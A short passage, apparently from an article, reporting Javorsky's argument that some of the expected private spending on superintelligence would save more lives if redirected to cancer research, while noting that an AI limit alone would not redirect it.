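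Javorsky argues that people who have cancer now can't wait for superintelligence either. She contrasts the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion in America with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. She thinks some of that money would save more lives if it went into medical data, trials and specialised tools. A limit on AI wouldn't move the money there by itself, since investors who could no longer fund a giant model might put it into something with no medical use.
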